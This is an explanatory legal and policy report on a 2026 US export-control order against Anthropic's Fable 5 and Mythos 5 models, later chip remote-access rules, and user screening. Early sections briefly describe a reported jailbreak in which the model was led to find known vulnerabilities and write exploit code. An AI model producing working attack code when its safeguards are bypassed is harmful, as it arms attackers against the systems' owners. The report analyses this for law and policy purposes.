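These concerns could all have been real, but they call for different remedies. For example, a better classifier can block a jailbreak but does nothing to protect vulnerable government computers. Sacks's explanation fits the outcome best, since the controls ended soon after Anthropic had dealt with the reported technique. Lutnick gave a similar account on September 2, when he told Axios that Anthropic had "done what we asked" (*Lutnick*, 2026).

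### Anthropic's account

In its June 12 statement, Anthropic called the order a misunderstanding. It said the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, which essentially consisted of asking Fable to read some code and fix the flaws. According to Anthropic, the demonstration it reviewed revealed a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known and that other public models could also find. It added that nobody had found a universal jailbreak despite thousands of hours of testing. The company complied with the order but argued that recalling models over flaws like this would stop nearly all new releases across the industry, because no developer can yet prevent every jailbreak.

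"Verbal" describes only what came from the government. Amazon had told Anthropic about its findings, and by that night the company had read a report it believed was the basis for the order. Anthropic therefore had some information to argue from, although officials had left it to guess what worried them. Its June 12 statement mentioned that Fable had identified vulnerabilities. Only the June 30 post added that the model had also written code to exploit one, and claimed that every other model Anthropic tested could do the same. The first description was therefore incomplete, though the added detail may not make the flaw any more serious.

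Anthropic showed Amazon's report to Katie Moussouris, a security expert, who agreed that the government's response was out of proportion. She told Axios that the researchers had asked the sort of questions people defending a system would ask.

The two sides disagree most sharply about whether Amodei refused. Sacks says he did, but a source close to Anthropic denies that the company refused to resolve the issue. Neither side disputes that Amodei argued the jailbreak was narrow, or that Fable stayed online until the order arrived. An official who wanted the model down by mid-afternoon could easily have taken that argument as a refusal, while Amodei could just as easily have thought the discussion was still going on.

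Anthropic told reporters the breach was easy to repair, which makes it harder to understand why it did not pause Fable for a few days. The government says it wanted a fix, but 90 minutes is not enough time to train and test a new classifier. In practice, Anthropic could have met the deadline only by withdrawing the models.

### The dispute with the Pentagon

Some critics suspect the flaw was a pretext. Early in 2026 the Pentagon had asked Anthropic to accept a contract allowing "any lawful purpose", but Anthropic wanted to rule out autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. When they could not agree, the administration told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models and labeled the company a "supply chain risk", a designation no American business had received before. In March a federal judge blocked the ban as "First Amendment retaliation", but an appeals court sided with the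 military in April, according to eWeek's *Anthropic vs Washington*.

That history makes retaliation plausible, because one judge had already concluded that this administration had punished Anthropic. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth added to the suspicion the day after the order, when he posted that the Pentagon had kicked Anthropic out of its building three months earlier and that "Every passing day proves why that was the right move" (Breaking Defense, 2026). The digital-rights group EFF, which filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the Pentagon case, points out that the government left other models with similar hacking capabilities unrestricted. But EFF also allowed that the order might have been a misguided security measure instead of a punishment.

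Several facts weaken the claim. Sacks and a White House official both denied any link to the Pentagon dispute. Their denials are weak evidence, but the complaint that started the episode came from one of Anthropic's largest investors, not from the Pentagon. Bessent, whom Jassy called, had been working to rebuild relations with Anthropic. On June 26, another developer said it was limiting the launch of its new models to a small group of partners at the government's request, which suggests that officials were worried about more than one company. Anthropic, however, received an order backed by criminal penalties rather than a request.

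Officials were reportedly considering controls before Fable's release. They may have already decided to act against Anthropic and been waiting for an opportunity. But their reported concern was foreign access to Mythos, which would be a security motive unrelated to the Pentagon contract.

Retaliation for the contract dispute is therefore possible, but nobody has produced direct evidence of it. The evidence better supports a more modest claim, that bad relations made officials quicker to resort to coercion. "They screwed us," one official told Axios, and a source familiar with the administration's thinking suggested that a change of attitude from Anthropic might settle the matter even if its models could still be jailbroken. Dean Ball, a former AI policy official in the same administration, could not tell whether the order was "lawfare against Anthropic in particular or extreme national-security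 hawkery".

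## Whether using a hosted model is an export

Even if the June order was an honest response to a dangerous flaw, good motives can't give officials a power that Congress withheld. The order had to rest on the export laws, which regulate exports. Lutnick had expanded those laws to cover the "mere usage" of AI models, according to Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick's Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026).

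Lutnick cited two provisions but said little about how they apply to a hosted model, so outside lawyers have had to work out the government's argument for themselves. It probably goes like this:

1. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are "technology" or "software" under the EAR.
2. Anthropic exports or "releases" the model when it answers a foreign person's prompt.
3. Section 744.22 of the EAR, the military-intelligence rule, lets BIS require a license for every foreign person in the world.
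4. Separately, ECRA's power to impose interim controls on emerging technologies lets the Commerce Department do the same by writing to one company.

Only one of the last two claims has to be right, because each describes an independent source of authority. But both powers cover only exports, reexports and in-country transfers. If answering a prompt is none of these, neither power lets Lutnick apply the order to ordinary users.

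### Whether a model is technology

Under ECRA, technology must be necessary for developing, making or using another item, as a jet engine's blueprint is for building the engine. It is harder to name an item that Fable is necessary for, and Mayer Brown points out that Lutnick named none. A model can help someone write a poem, a tax return or a computer virus, but people can write all of these without it.

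The government has a better argument if it focuses on the weights, which Rozenshtein treats as the technology itself and which BIS put on the control list in 2025. But according to Mayer Brown, the department had never before controlled a model separately from its weights or source code. The EAR's definition of technology does include the word "models", but the word has been there since at least 1996 and was not written with chatbots in mind.

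The government could classify the model as software instead of technology, but that would weaken its case for controlling access by foreigners inside the United States, because giving them object code is not a deemed export. The ECRA provision on interim controls also mentions only technology.

A control on weights would apply to some of Anthropic's foreign employees but not to its customers, because it depends on a person's access to the weights rather than on who employs them. A foreign engineer who copies the weights file to a new server, or opens it to study the numbers, has received the technology. A customer who sends a prompt never receives the file, and neither does a foreign accountant at Anthropic who only chats with Fable.

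On June 26, Lutnick exempted Anthropic's foreign staff from the Mythos requirement but kept it for foreign customers outside the approved organizations. The exempted staff were among the people over whom he had the best legal claim.

### What the user receives

The letter covered foreigners in two ways. For people abroad, it restricted "sending or taking" the model out of the United States. But the software stays in the country when a foreigner prompts a model on American servers, as Rasser (2026) notes in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*. If Anthropic copied the weights to a foreign data center, that transfer would be an export, but answering prompts from that copy would still transfer only text.

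To treat use by a foreigner inside the United States as an export, the government has to show a "release". Under BIS's *§ 734.15 Release*, the foreigner must actually receive technology or source code. BIS adopted its current definitions of "export" and "release" in a 2016 rule, *Revisions to Definitions in the Export Administration Regulations*. According to the Harvard Law Review essay, BIS explained then that "merely seeing an item briefly" is not necessarily a release, and that "theoretical or potential access" is not one either, because neither necessarily reveals the technology. The essay therefore calls it "a considerable stretch" to say that Anthropic has released the model's technology to someone who only reads its answers.

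BIS had also treated cloud computing as a service outside the EAR. Mayer Brown cites three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, in which the agency said that using software remotely is not an export if the user receives no technology or source code. So a Brazilian architect can use American design software through a web browser without the vendor exporting the program. Companies have relied on these opinions for years, and BIS still had them on its website in June 2026.

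Congress seems to have understood the law the same way. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS authority over remote access. Both Rozenshtein and Mayer Brown take this as a sign that BIS lacked that authority. But the bill is weaker evidence than the opinions, because legislators sometimes pass bills to settle doubts about existing law.

BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* gives the government some support. Under it, nobody may rely on an advisory opinion as a determination that an item is "subject to the EAR". It also describes only how far BIS has used its legal authority, not how far that authority extends. BIS could therefore try to rewrite the definition of "release" to include hosted access, and a court would then have to decide whether ECRA allows that. But Lutnick left the definition unchanged and applied it to hosted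 access, which BIS had long treated as outside it. Courts sometimes accept an agency's reading of its own unclear rule, but less readily when the new reading surprises people who relied on the old one.

### Distillation and dangerous answers

The government could argue that access to a hosted model is equivalent to a transfer, even if users receive only text, because they can use that text to train another model, a process called distillation. Anthropic has warned about distillation itself, so it would find this argument awkward to dismiss.

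The Harvard essay answers the distillation argument by citing the exclusion for object code, which applies even though engineers can sometimes reconstruct a program's source code from its object code with a lot of work. By the same reasoning, the possibility of distilling a model should not turn every use of it into a release. The comparison isn't exact, because BIS wrote an explicit exclusion for object code but none for the outputs of AI models. But the distillation argument is also far too broad. Anyone who offers a hosted model runs some risk of distillation, so offering any American chatbot to foreign users would be an export, even though one person asking for a soup recipe learns almost nothing about how to copy the model. The argument makes more sense for a customer who sends millions of systematic queries.

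Rozenshtein's theory is that some model outputs are themselves controlled technology. This avoids the dispute over whether access to a hosted model is an export, because the user clearly receives the text. It is also the theory closest to what officials said they feared.

Treating a model's outputs as the export does not fit the order very well. Lutnick required a license for the two models, and the Harvard essay notes that he did not mention particular outputs or identify any controlled items that they would help someone make or use. Nearly all of a model's answers are harmless, and the dangerous ones did not exist yet when Lutnick signed the letter. Rozenshtein argues that the government would have to defend the order as a precaution by showing that Anthropic's safeguards could not be trusted to stop the controlled answers. The legal question would then depend on how reliable the safeguards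 were, which Anthropic and the administration already disputed.

The flaw that Amazon reported shows that applying this theory would require fine distinctions between a model's answers. The EAR does not cover information that is already public. The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) reports Anthropic's position that the vulnerabilities Fable found were publicly known. If they were, a description of them would probably be exempt, but the code Fable wrote to exploit one of them would not be public just because the vulnerability was.

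Mayer Brown suggests that BIS may have been trying to deal with the models' offensive outputs, without claiming authority over AI models in general. That would make the order a much narrower precedent. If BIS was claiming that general authority, any company whose foreign customers use an AI product online might need a license.

### Published software and free speech

Section 734.7 of the EAR exempts unclassified technology and software that a company has made available to the public without restricting its further distribution. One example in the rule is a subscription open to anyone who wants to buy the information. Anthropic sold the general public access to Fable, and the Harvard essay calls this exemption a "plausible out" for the company.

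The exemption is probably a poor fit for the model itself. Subscribers could buy answers, but they could not obtain the weights or pass them on. Anthropic also refused customers in China, so the subscription was not open to everyone. It offered Mythos only to selected partners.

Still, the exemption makes the government's position harder to keep consistent. If Fable's answers do not reveal the underlying technology, Anthropic has neither published it nor released it to foreigners. If they do reveal it, Anthropic was revealing it to almost anyone who signed up, which looks much more like publication. The government would then have to argue that Anthropic's terms of use were too restrictive for this to count as publication. BIS can avoid this problem by writing exceptions into section 734.7, as it has for certain encryption software and for files that machines can use to make guns, but it has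 not written one for AI models.

The exemption also reflects a concern for free speech. Fable's answers are mostly text, and the order required an American company to get the government's permission before sending that text to foreign readers. Because Anthropic had to shut the model down, Americans could not read its answers either. Court cases over encryption in the 1990s partly support the idea that computer code can be speech.

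The government would reply that it restricted a tool because of what the tool can do, regardless of the opinions in its answers. This is convincing for working cyberattack code, which does damage when someone runs it, but much less so for a history essay. A court would also have to decide whose speech a model's answer is, since Anthropic did not write it and the user only asked for it.

### A military-intelligence rule applied to everyone

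BIS introduced the military-intelligence controls in January 2021, in *Expansion of Certain End-Use and End-User Controls*. BIS's published text of section 744.22 names six countries, including China and Russia, and also covers those under the strictest US embargoes, such as Iran and North Korea. An is-informed letter under this section must concern "specific exports" that might reach a military-intelligence use or agency of one of these countries.

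Some of the section's wording favors the government. The power covers the agencies' people wherever they are, as well as diversion, so the original customer doesn't have to be a spy. A Russian intelligence officer could open an account in Brazil or borrow one in Germany, and blocking users in Russia would not stop him. Mayer Brown also finds support in the public record for BIS's conclusion that foreign military intelligence might exploit the models, given the models' reported hacking ability.

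Under the definitions, a military-intelligence "use" has to involve certain military items, for example by operating or repairing them, so using Fable to break into a bank might not qualify. But the department could instead rely on the risk that the model would reach an intelligence agency, whatever the agency wanted it for.

The main difficulty is the order's breadth. The rule refers to "specific exports", which is an odd way to describe every possible transaction with every foreign person, and Mayer Brown knows of no precedent for using the rule worldwide. BIS designed the rest of the section for suspicious customers. An applicant must report everything it knows about the military-intelligence use or user, and BIS starts from a presumption of denial. If Anthropic had applied on behalf of a Canadian developer who builds software for lawyers, it would have had no intelligence connection to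 report, but it would still have faced a standard of review meant for agencies like Russia's GRU.

The reasoning about diversion also doesn't explain why the order covered only foreigners, since the same Russian officer could borrow an American's account. The order may have exempted Americans because export law gives BIS little power over their use of an American service at home, but that gap makes the control a weak protection against the risk Lutnick described.

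### Interim controls by letter

ECRA's interim-control power at first seems a better fit. The text published by FindLaw allows interim controls on emerging technologies, "such as by informing a person that a license is required for export". Congress therefore expected the department to write to individual companies, and the power is not limited to military intelligence or particular countries.

But the power applies to technology "identified pursuant to subsection (a)", which sets out a procedure. Under the statute, as reproduced in CustomsMobile's *Requirements to identify and control the export of emerging and foundational technologies*, the president must set up a regular process in which Commerce, Defense, Energy, State and other agencies identify the technologies essential to national security. The process must include public notice and comment. In *The Export Control Reform Act and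 Possible New Controls* (2018), the law firm Akin Gump also read the new law as requiring a "regular order process" among the agencies.

In the June letter that Rep. Liccardo's office published, the four House members also asked whether the department had followed this process before treating the models as an emerging technology and, if not, what allowed it to skip the process. Kessler later testified that is-informed letters don't need review by other agencies. That answers the members' questions for the military-intelligence rule, which requires no such review, but not for a power that Congress tied to an interagency process.

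The government's best answer is that the power to impose "interim" controls would be of little use if officials first had to collect public comments for months while a dangerous product stayed on sale. That is a reasonable argument about what Congress wanted, but the statute's text supports the opposite reading. It lets the department choose a quick form of control for a technology that the process has already identified, and does not expressly let the department skip the identification.

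BIS could also have acted quickly through 0Y521, a holding category of the Commerce Control List. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could publish a temporary control there once it had identified the technical features of a model that concerned it. The control would apply to every developer with a similar model. BIS would also have to define which models it covered, which it avoided by sending a letter to one company.

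### Why sanctions law is no easier

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), the basis for most US sanctions, covers some things that export law does not, including dealings in property in which a foreigner has an interest. The Treasury's Russia sanctions already restrict certain cloud services. The Harvard essay concludes that IEEPA would have been an "even shakier" basis for the administration to use here than the EAR.

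The main obstacle to using IEEPA is the Berman Amendment, which prevents the president from using the law to restrict "informational materials" such as books and films, and Fable's answers arguably qualify. The Treasury also has no direct equivalent of an is-informed letter. An existing emergency order on foreign threats to American information technology is a poor fit because it targets imports and requires officials to identify particular foreign adversaries, and it would be strange to name Canada or Britain as one.

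Commerce can't simply adopt the Treasury's approach to cloud services, because the two departments act under different statutes. Even if the Treasury is right that providing a cloud service is a "transaction" under IEEPA, that wouldn't make it a "release" under the EAR.

### The case for the order

Some lawyers find the order easier to defend. In *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, the export attorney Dilyn Loveless calls the government's case "persuasive". Loveless argues that export controls have always covered intangible technology and software, and that an advanced AI model is the sort of dual-use capability they exist to govern. If officials believed a jailbreak could give foreigners access to cyberattack tools, the cautious course was to stop the deemed export at once and argue about the technical details later. On this view, the system worked as designed because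 officials used a broad power quickly, before anyone was hurt.

Loveless notes that Anthropic and the government agree that the government may restrict dangerous AI exports, but disagree about how serious a flaw must be to justify a restriction and what process officials should follow. Rozenshtein has more doubts but still calls the legal framework "facially plausible", unlike the Pentagon's attempt to label Anthropic a supply chain risk.

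This is a strong account of what export controls are for. A foreign agency that can use a powerful hacking model whenever it likes has gained much of what it would get from owning the weights, and it may matter little to the agency that the weights stayed in the United States. A rule about capabilities that didn't cover such access would miss much of what it was meant to control. But Loveless assumes that there was a deemed export to stop, which is the point in dispute. The argument shows why Congress might want to control hosted access more clearly than it shows that Congress has already done so.

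### The Legion lawsuit and the limits of court review

Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, brought the first legal challenge. It filed *Legion Legaltech v. United States* in the federal district court in Washington on June 23, 2026, naming Lutnick among the defendants. According to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026), the company said it had a contractual right to use Fable, which was "integral" to its platform. It asked the court to cancel the order and planned to seek a preliminary injunction suspending the order while the case proceeded. An Anthropic spokesperson responded to the suit by saying Anthropic was "grateful to the administration" for working to resolve the matter, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026).

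Legion argued that the order "exceeds every source of statutory authority on which it could conceivably rest", and that the department had gone beyond ECRA, IEEPA and the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), the general law on how federal agencies make decisions and how courts review them. Lutnick's letter relied on ECRA, so Legion's argument about the Berman Amendment would have mattered mainly if the government had fallen back on IEEPA.

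Legion also invoked the major questions doctrine, under which courts expect Congress to clearly authorize an agency to use a power of great economic or political importance. Rasser considers this Legion's most consequential argument, because the doctrine was central to the Supreme Court's February 2026 decision against the administration's emergency tariffs. The government could respond that Congress passed ECRA to let officials restrict exports for national security, so ECRA fits these controls more closely than IEEPA fit tariffs. But that response again assumes that using a hosted model is an export.

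ECRA itself would have been a serious obstacle. Section 4821 of title 50 exempts actions under ECRA from the APA's main provisions on rulemaking and judicial review. In *Changji Esquel Textile v. Raimondo* (2022), the federal appeals court in Washington applied this exemption to a Chinese textile company that BIS had put on a trade blacklist. Because the company could not sue under the APA, it had to show that BIS had violated a specific and unambiguous command in the statute, and it failed to do so.

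Legion sued in the same circuit, so it would have faced the same test. The meaning of "release" is probably too debatable for a challenger to win on that ground alone. The missing interagency process is a stronger ground, because the statute requires it. But the government could have defended the order under the military-intelligence rule instead.

Challengers can also bring constitutional claims, and judges have responded to them differently in Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. In August 2026 Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, ruled that the Pentagon had illegally punished Anthropic for its criticism (Huamani 2026, *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*). In a separate case, a divided appeals court in Washington has since ruled that the Pentagon was justified in citing national security when it excluded Anthropic's models from its supply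 chain (Law360, *DC Circ. Denies Anthropic's Security Risk Suit Against DOD*). Both cases involved other statutes, so neither decides whether a prompt is an export.

Anthropic might have had a better chance as a defendant. If it had kept serving foreign users and been prosecuted, the government would have had to prove that answering a prompt was an export. But the company would have had to risk criminal penalties, and it obeyed the order instead.

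No court ruled on Legion's arguments. The company dropped its suit after Anthropic restored access, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. Shutzer, one of Legion's lawyers, said the case had been about "whether a federal agency can shut off commercial AI infrastructure without warning". The government did not abandon its position. When Lutnick withdrew the controls, he still described access to the models in the language of exports and deemed exports. At the July hearing covered by S&P Global, Kessler said companies now knew that BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not show the models to the government first.

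## Remote access to chips in foreign data centers

Five months after the June order, the Commerce Department restricted another online service that foreigners use, the rental of computing power. It regulated the chips, which have to be shipped to a data center before anyone can rent them, instead of claiming again that using the service was an export.

### Renting what a company could not buy

A Chinese company cannot avoid the chip controls by ordering through a foreign subsidiary. Since November 2023, according to Hogan Lovells' *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement* (2026), sellers have needed a license to supply any company that is headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. In May 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security issued guidance confirming that this requirement still applied because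 it predated the AI Diffusion Rule, which the agency had stopped enforcing.

The subsidiary could still rent the chips from a Malaysian company, which would buy them, install them near Johor and give the subsidiary a login. BIS's advisory opinions had left cloud computing outside the EAR. The law firm Wiley Rein concludes in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) that data centers could therefore lawfully serve customers in places where shipping the same chips would have required a license. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) reports that Rep. Michael Lawler, a New York Republican, told Congress this gave China "a real tool to sidestep" the controls.

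Renting chips is nearly as good as owning them for training a model, because the renter keeps the finished weights. A January 2026 BIS rule in the Federal Register required some buyers of American chips in China to screen out unauthorized remote users, but this condition applied only to sales under that rule.

### The November rule

BIS released a broader rule on November 16, 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the press release, describes the aim as bringing protections on remote access closer to the existing controls on shipping chips. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's official replacement for "artificial intelligence".)

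The Bureau of Industry and Security's rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) adds section 744.24 to the EAR. Anyone who exports, reexports or transfers advanced chips within a foreign country needs a license if they know that a data center will use the chips to give "direct or indirect access to a significant volume of computing power" to companies that would need a license to buy them. BIS will review applications case by case, which is milder than the presumption of denial that the 2023 chip rule applied when such companies wanted to buy chips.

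A seller cannot avoid the rule by building the chips into a foreign product. The EAR normally do not cover a foreign-made item that contains only a small share of American content, but Morrison Foerster points out that this exception does not apply here.

"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, the measure used in the chip rules. Perkins Coie's conversion for the 2025 country caps implies about 15,800 units per high-end chip of that time, so the limit is roughly 760 such chips. The Diffusion Rule would have let an ordinary foreign buyer import 26.9 million units a year without a license, more than twice that limit, according to Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence “Diffusion” Rulemaking*.

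A rough calculation shows what a tenant could do with chips just under the limit:

- With 16-bit arithmetic, 12 million units is 750,000 trillion operations a second, or 7.5 × 10^17.
- If the chips reach 40% of that in practice, a plausible rate for training, they perform about 2.6 × 10^22 operations a day.
- In 90 days they perform about 2.3 × 10^24, enough to train a model with 30 billion parameters on 13 trillion tokens.
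- Reaching 10^26 operations, the old threshold for controlled weights, would take more than ten years.

The limit therefore leaves room for useful mid-sized models but not for training the largest ones.

BIS counts the computing power at a single data center or across "linked" ones, which share resources and balance their workloads as a unified whole. A Chinese company could apparently rent 700 chips from each of five unconnected operators without exceeding the limit at any of them. It would struggle to train one large model that way, because the chips have to exchange results constantly, but it could run five separate experiments. An operator with several small Chinese tenants would be unwise to apply the limit to each one separately, because BIS refers to access for "an entity" in one passage and for "companies" in another.

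The section exempts commercial recommender systems, the software that online shops and social networks use to choose what to show people. BIS considers them harmless to national security. The exemption suggests that the control covers running models as well as training them, since recommenders mostly use chips to run existing models. BIS says it is worried about both uses for advanced models.

### Five more countries

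Separately, the rule requires a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, no matter who the data center's customers are. BIS says these countries present "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion". The commerce secretary can add others after consulting the secretary of state or the national security adviser. Governments that tolerate evasion may face import restrictions or a lower status in the export control system.

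This requirement does not apply to chips for companies with a headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States, provided that the shipments are reported. Stan (2026), in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, writes that the American companies must file monthly reports. But Morrison Foerster says that whoever exports, reexports or transfers the chips must report, which will often be the supplier rather than the American company receiving them.

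### When each part takes effect

News summaries differ on the dates. ABC News reported on November 16 that the rule had taken effect immediately. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reports that companies with pending or ongoing chip sales have 90 days to get licenses. The rule itself gives the 90 days to data centers that were already serving the restricted customers.

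| Provision | Date |
|---|---|
| New license requirements, including those for the five countries | November 19, 2026, the day of publication |
| Shipments already on their way | A 30-day grace period, if they meet certain conditions |
| Data centers that served restricted customers before publication | License needed within 90 days, so by February 17, 2027 |
| Public comments | Until January 19, 2027 |

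The license requirement began in November, but a supplier who relied on Johnson's version might keep shipping chips to Malaysia until February. The rule also covers data centers in any foreign country if the customer is headquartered in an embargoed one, whereas Johnson places the data centers themselves in embargoed countries.

### Regulating the chip instead of the use

According to Wiley Rein, the rule "materially narrows" BIS's old position on cloud computing without entirely overturning it. Renting computing power is still not an export, and the customer renting it does not need a license. The chip's supplier needs one because it is sending the chip abroad for a restricted end use.

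BIS controls chips that are already abroad on a different legal basis, the in-country transfer. If a data center starts providing significant computing power to a Chinese company, BIS treats this as a change of use, and the operator or owner needs a license even if it took no part in the original export.

In June, Lutnick had no comparable event to regulate, because Anthropic could serve a foreign customer without sending the model's weights anywhere. He therefore had to treat the customer's access as an export. BIS could use the November method for a model only if a developer had copied the weights to a foreign data center. It could then base the license requirement for that copy on who would be allowed to use the model there.

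Data center operators can also comply more easily than Anthropic could. An operator that rents out 800 expensive chips has a contract with the tenant and can ask who owns the tenant. Unlike Anthropic, it does not need to know the nationality of everyone who logs in.

But the November method also has gaps. If a Chinese company rents chips in Virginia, nobody has exported the chips, so the rule appears not to apply. A data center in Malaysia that has served the same Chinese tenant since 2025 may not have changed how it uses the chips, which makes it hard to identify a transfer. BIS tells such operators to get a license within the 90 days or "face future export restrictions". Losing access to new American chips would seriously threaten most data centers, but it is different from a penalty for an illegal transfer. Morrison Foerster also considers BIS's claims about the legal status of earlier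 rental arrangements open to challenge.

### A Malaysian data center with a Chinese-owned tenant

Suppose a Malaysian company wants 2,000 chips, each rated at 15,800 units, for a new data center in Johor. A Singapore company whose parent is in Shanghai plans to rent 800 of them to train a model.

The supplier needs a license because the chips are going to Malaysia, and it would need one even if every tenant were Malaysian. The tenant also triggers section 744.24, despite its Singapore address, because its ultimate parent is in China and the 800 chips provide 12.64 million units. Declining to ask about tenants doesn't protect the supplier, since BIS can treat willful avoidance of the facts as knowledge.

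If the tenant took only 500 chips, or 7.9 million units, the supplier would need only the license for Malaysia. If the operator then gave the same tenant 300 more chips at a linked site in Thailand, the total would again be 12.64 million units.

The tenant might instead start with 500 chips and ask for 300 more a year later. The supplier would have done nothing wrong if it did not know about this plan when it shipped the chips. The operator would have to get a license before agreeing to provide the additional 300, even though it bought the chips lawfully and they would stay in the same racks.

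An American cloud company running the same data center would not need the license for Malaysia, as long as the required reports were filed. It would still need a license under section 744.24 for the tenant with 800 chips. If that tenant used the chips only to recommend products to shoppers, section 744.24 would not apply to either operator. The Malaysian company's supplier would still need the license for Malaysia.

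### The Remote Access Security Act

Lawler introduced the Remote Access Security Act in 2025 to extend export controls to remote access, and the House passed it in January 2026. In mid-November, ABC News still listed House passage as the bill's latest step. Unless the Senate passes it before this Congress ends on January 3, 2027, its supporters will have to introduce it again.

The act would still matter even though BIS now has its own rule. If Congress gave BIS power over remote access, the agency would not need to find an exported chip or a change of use, and it could restrict a Chinese company from renting chips in Virginia. A later administration could repeal the November rule on its own, but it would need Congress to repeal a statute. A law broad enough to cover software would also give the government a much firmer basis for an order like the one in June.

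Senators have proposed other measures, including one that would have the Commerce Department track AI chips to make sure they stay in authorized locations. Tracking could expose smuggling, but it would not reveal who was renting a chip that had stayed in an authorized location.

### What investigators found at Megaspeed

Megaspeed, a Singapore company, shows why rental and smuggling are hard to tell apart. It rents computing power to Chinese companies from chips in Southeast Asian data centers, including some in Malaysia. US officials also suspect it of diverting Nvidia chips to China itself. Before November, BIS's position on cloud computing allowed the rental business, but sending the chips to China without a license would have been illegal. A company with many Chinese tenants has an ordinary reason to order huge numbers of chips for Malaysia, so its orders alone would not show whether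 the chips stayed there.

According to a Commerce and Justice Department statement reported by ABC News, Commerce opened an investigation in 2024 and in May 2025 asked Nvidia for its records of sales to Megaspeed. Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list the following month. American agents and Singapore police then inspected Megaspeed's sites, and the Justice Department took over the criminal investigation. Singapore has separately investigated possible false declarations about servers that went through the country to Malaysia.

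Investigators therefore relied on sales records and physical inspections, and they were slow. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that Commerce had been late to restrict Nvidia's exports to Megaspeed. President Trump suggested that Lutnick may have waited to avoid a "blow up" with China. If so, part of the delay was a political choice that better detection would not have prevented.

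The November rule would let BIS examine such orders before the chips left for Malaysia. But a buyer can lie on a license application as easily as on a customs declaration, so someone would still have to visit the data center afterward and count the chips.

### Objections from industry

Companies have until January to file formal comments, but some of their complaints are already clear. In August, Wang (2026) warned in *US weighs limits on China's access to chips in overseas data centers* that limits on remote use could mean more compliance work for cloud providers and data center operators in Southeast Asia. An operator now has to trace each large tenant's ownership, and check again if the tenant is sold or rents more chips. BIS calls the rule "a logical extension of existing controls", and chip suppliers have had to check for Chinese parent companies since 2023. But a supplier can do most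 of that work before a sale, while an operator has to keep doing it for as long as it rents out the chips.

The limit on linked data centers has another drawback. Morrison Foerster advises operators with several sites to consider separating the computing power they offer Chinese companies from everyone else's. Operators link their sites so that idle chips at one can do work from another, and separation would lose some of that benefit. BIS can reply that without such a provision, an operator could spread one Chinese customer's work across several buildings and stay under the limit in each.

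The exemption for recommender systems may be difficult to apply because a cloud operator can see how many chips a tenant uses more easily than what the tenant is computing. A tenant can also run a recommender system on the chips and later use them to train a language model. To rely on the exemption, an operator must either trust the tenant or monitor its work closely enough to worry customers with trade secrets.

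Local operators also have reason to resent the exclusion for American companies. A Malaysian data center has to wait for its supplier to get a license, while an American competitor nearby can receive the same chips without one. The administration had criticized the Diffusion Rule for treating friendly countries as second-tier, and five of those countries now have grounds for a similar complaint. Defenders of the new rule can point out that it singles out far fewer countries, and that American officials can investigate an American company more easily than a Malaysian one.

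Other critics object to how the government made the rule. Commerce used its authority under ECRA to skip the usual advance notice and comment, which Johnson says agencies often do only in emergencies. The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the text, and Stan quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, who had "never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS". Advance notice would have given Chinese companies time to sign new leases, which is a fair reason to act quickly. But BIS had known since at least 2009 that its rules did not cover cloud computing, which weakens the claim of urgency.

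## Finding out who is using a model

A data center operator with one large Chinese tenant can read the contract and look up the parent company, but the provider of a hosted model has to screen millions of users it doesn't know. When the Commerce Department demanded this of Anthropic in June, the company shut down its models for everyone.

A narrower order might be workable, depending on what the provider has to check. A control on hosted access can depend on the user's location or nationality, who owns the customer, or how the customer plans to use the model.

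| Test | Evidence available to the provider | Cost of checking | Wrongly caught | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Location | Network address, phone number, billing country | Very low, because software does it | Permitted users who are traveling | People who connect through another country |
| Nationality | Nothing reliable until the user shows documents | High, because every person needs a check | Americans without the right papers | People using someone else's account or papers |
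| Ownership | Company name and registration number, then corporate records | Moderate for each company, low for each user | Ordinary staff of foreign-owned firms | Employees who sign up privately |
| Intended use | Prompts, patterns over time, the customer's description of the work | Low for automatic screening, high for vetting | Researchers doing sensitive but legitimate work | Users whose harmful requests look routine |

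### Location

A user's location is the easiest thing to check because every request comes with a network address. OpenAI uses these addresses to block direct access from mainland China. But The Next Web's *The Singapore side door* reports that Google, which sells its AI tools in Singapore and Hong Kong, concedes that geographic limits do little to stop a determined user.

A location test suits a rule about particular countries, such as section 744.22 of the EAR, but it cannot enforce an order that also covers foreigners inside the United States.

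### Why nationality is the hardest test

A person of any nationality can have an email address, a credit card and an internet connection in Boston. The provider therefore has to ask for documents to establish a user's nationality, but most documents don't show it either.

Anthropic already asks some users for a government-issued photo ID, and sometimes a live selfie, through the company Persona. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* lists driver's licenses among the accepted documents. A license is good evidence of who somebody is, but it doesn't show whether they are American, because American states also issue licenses to foreigners. A US passport would show that, but many Americans don't have one. A French passport wouldn't be enough to class its holder as foreign under the controls, because they may also have a green card or American citizenship.

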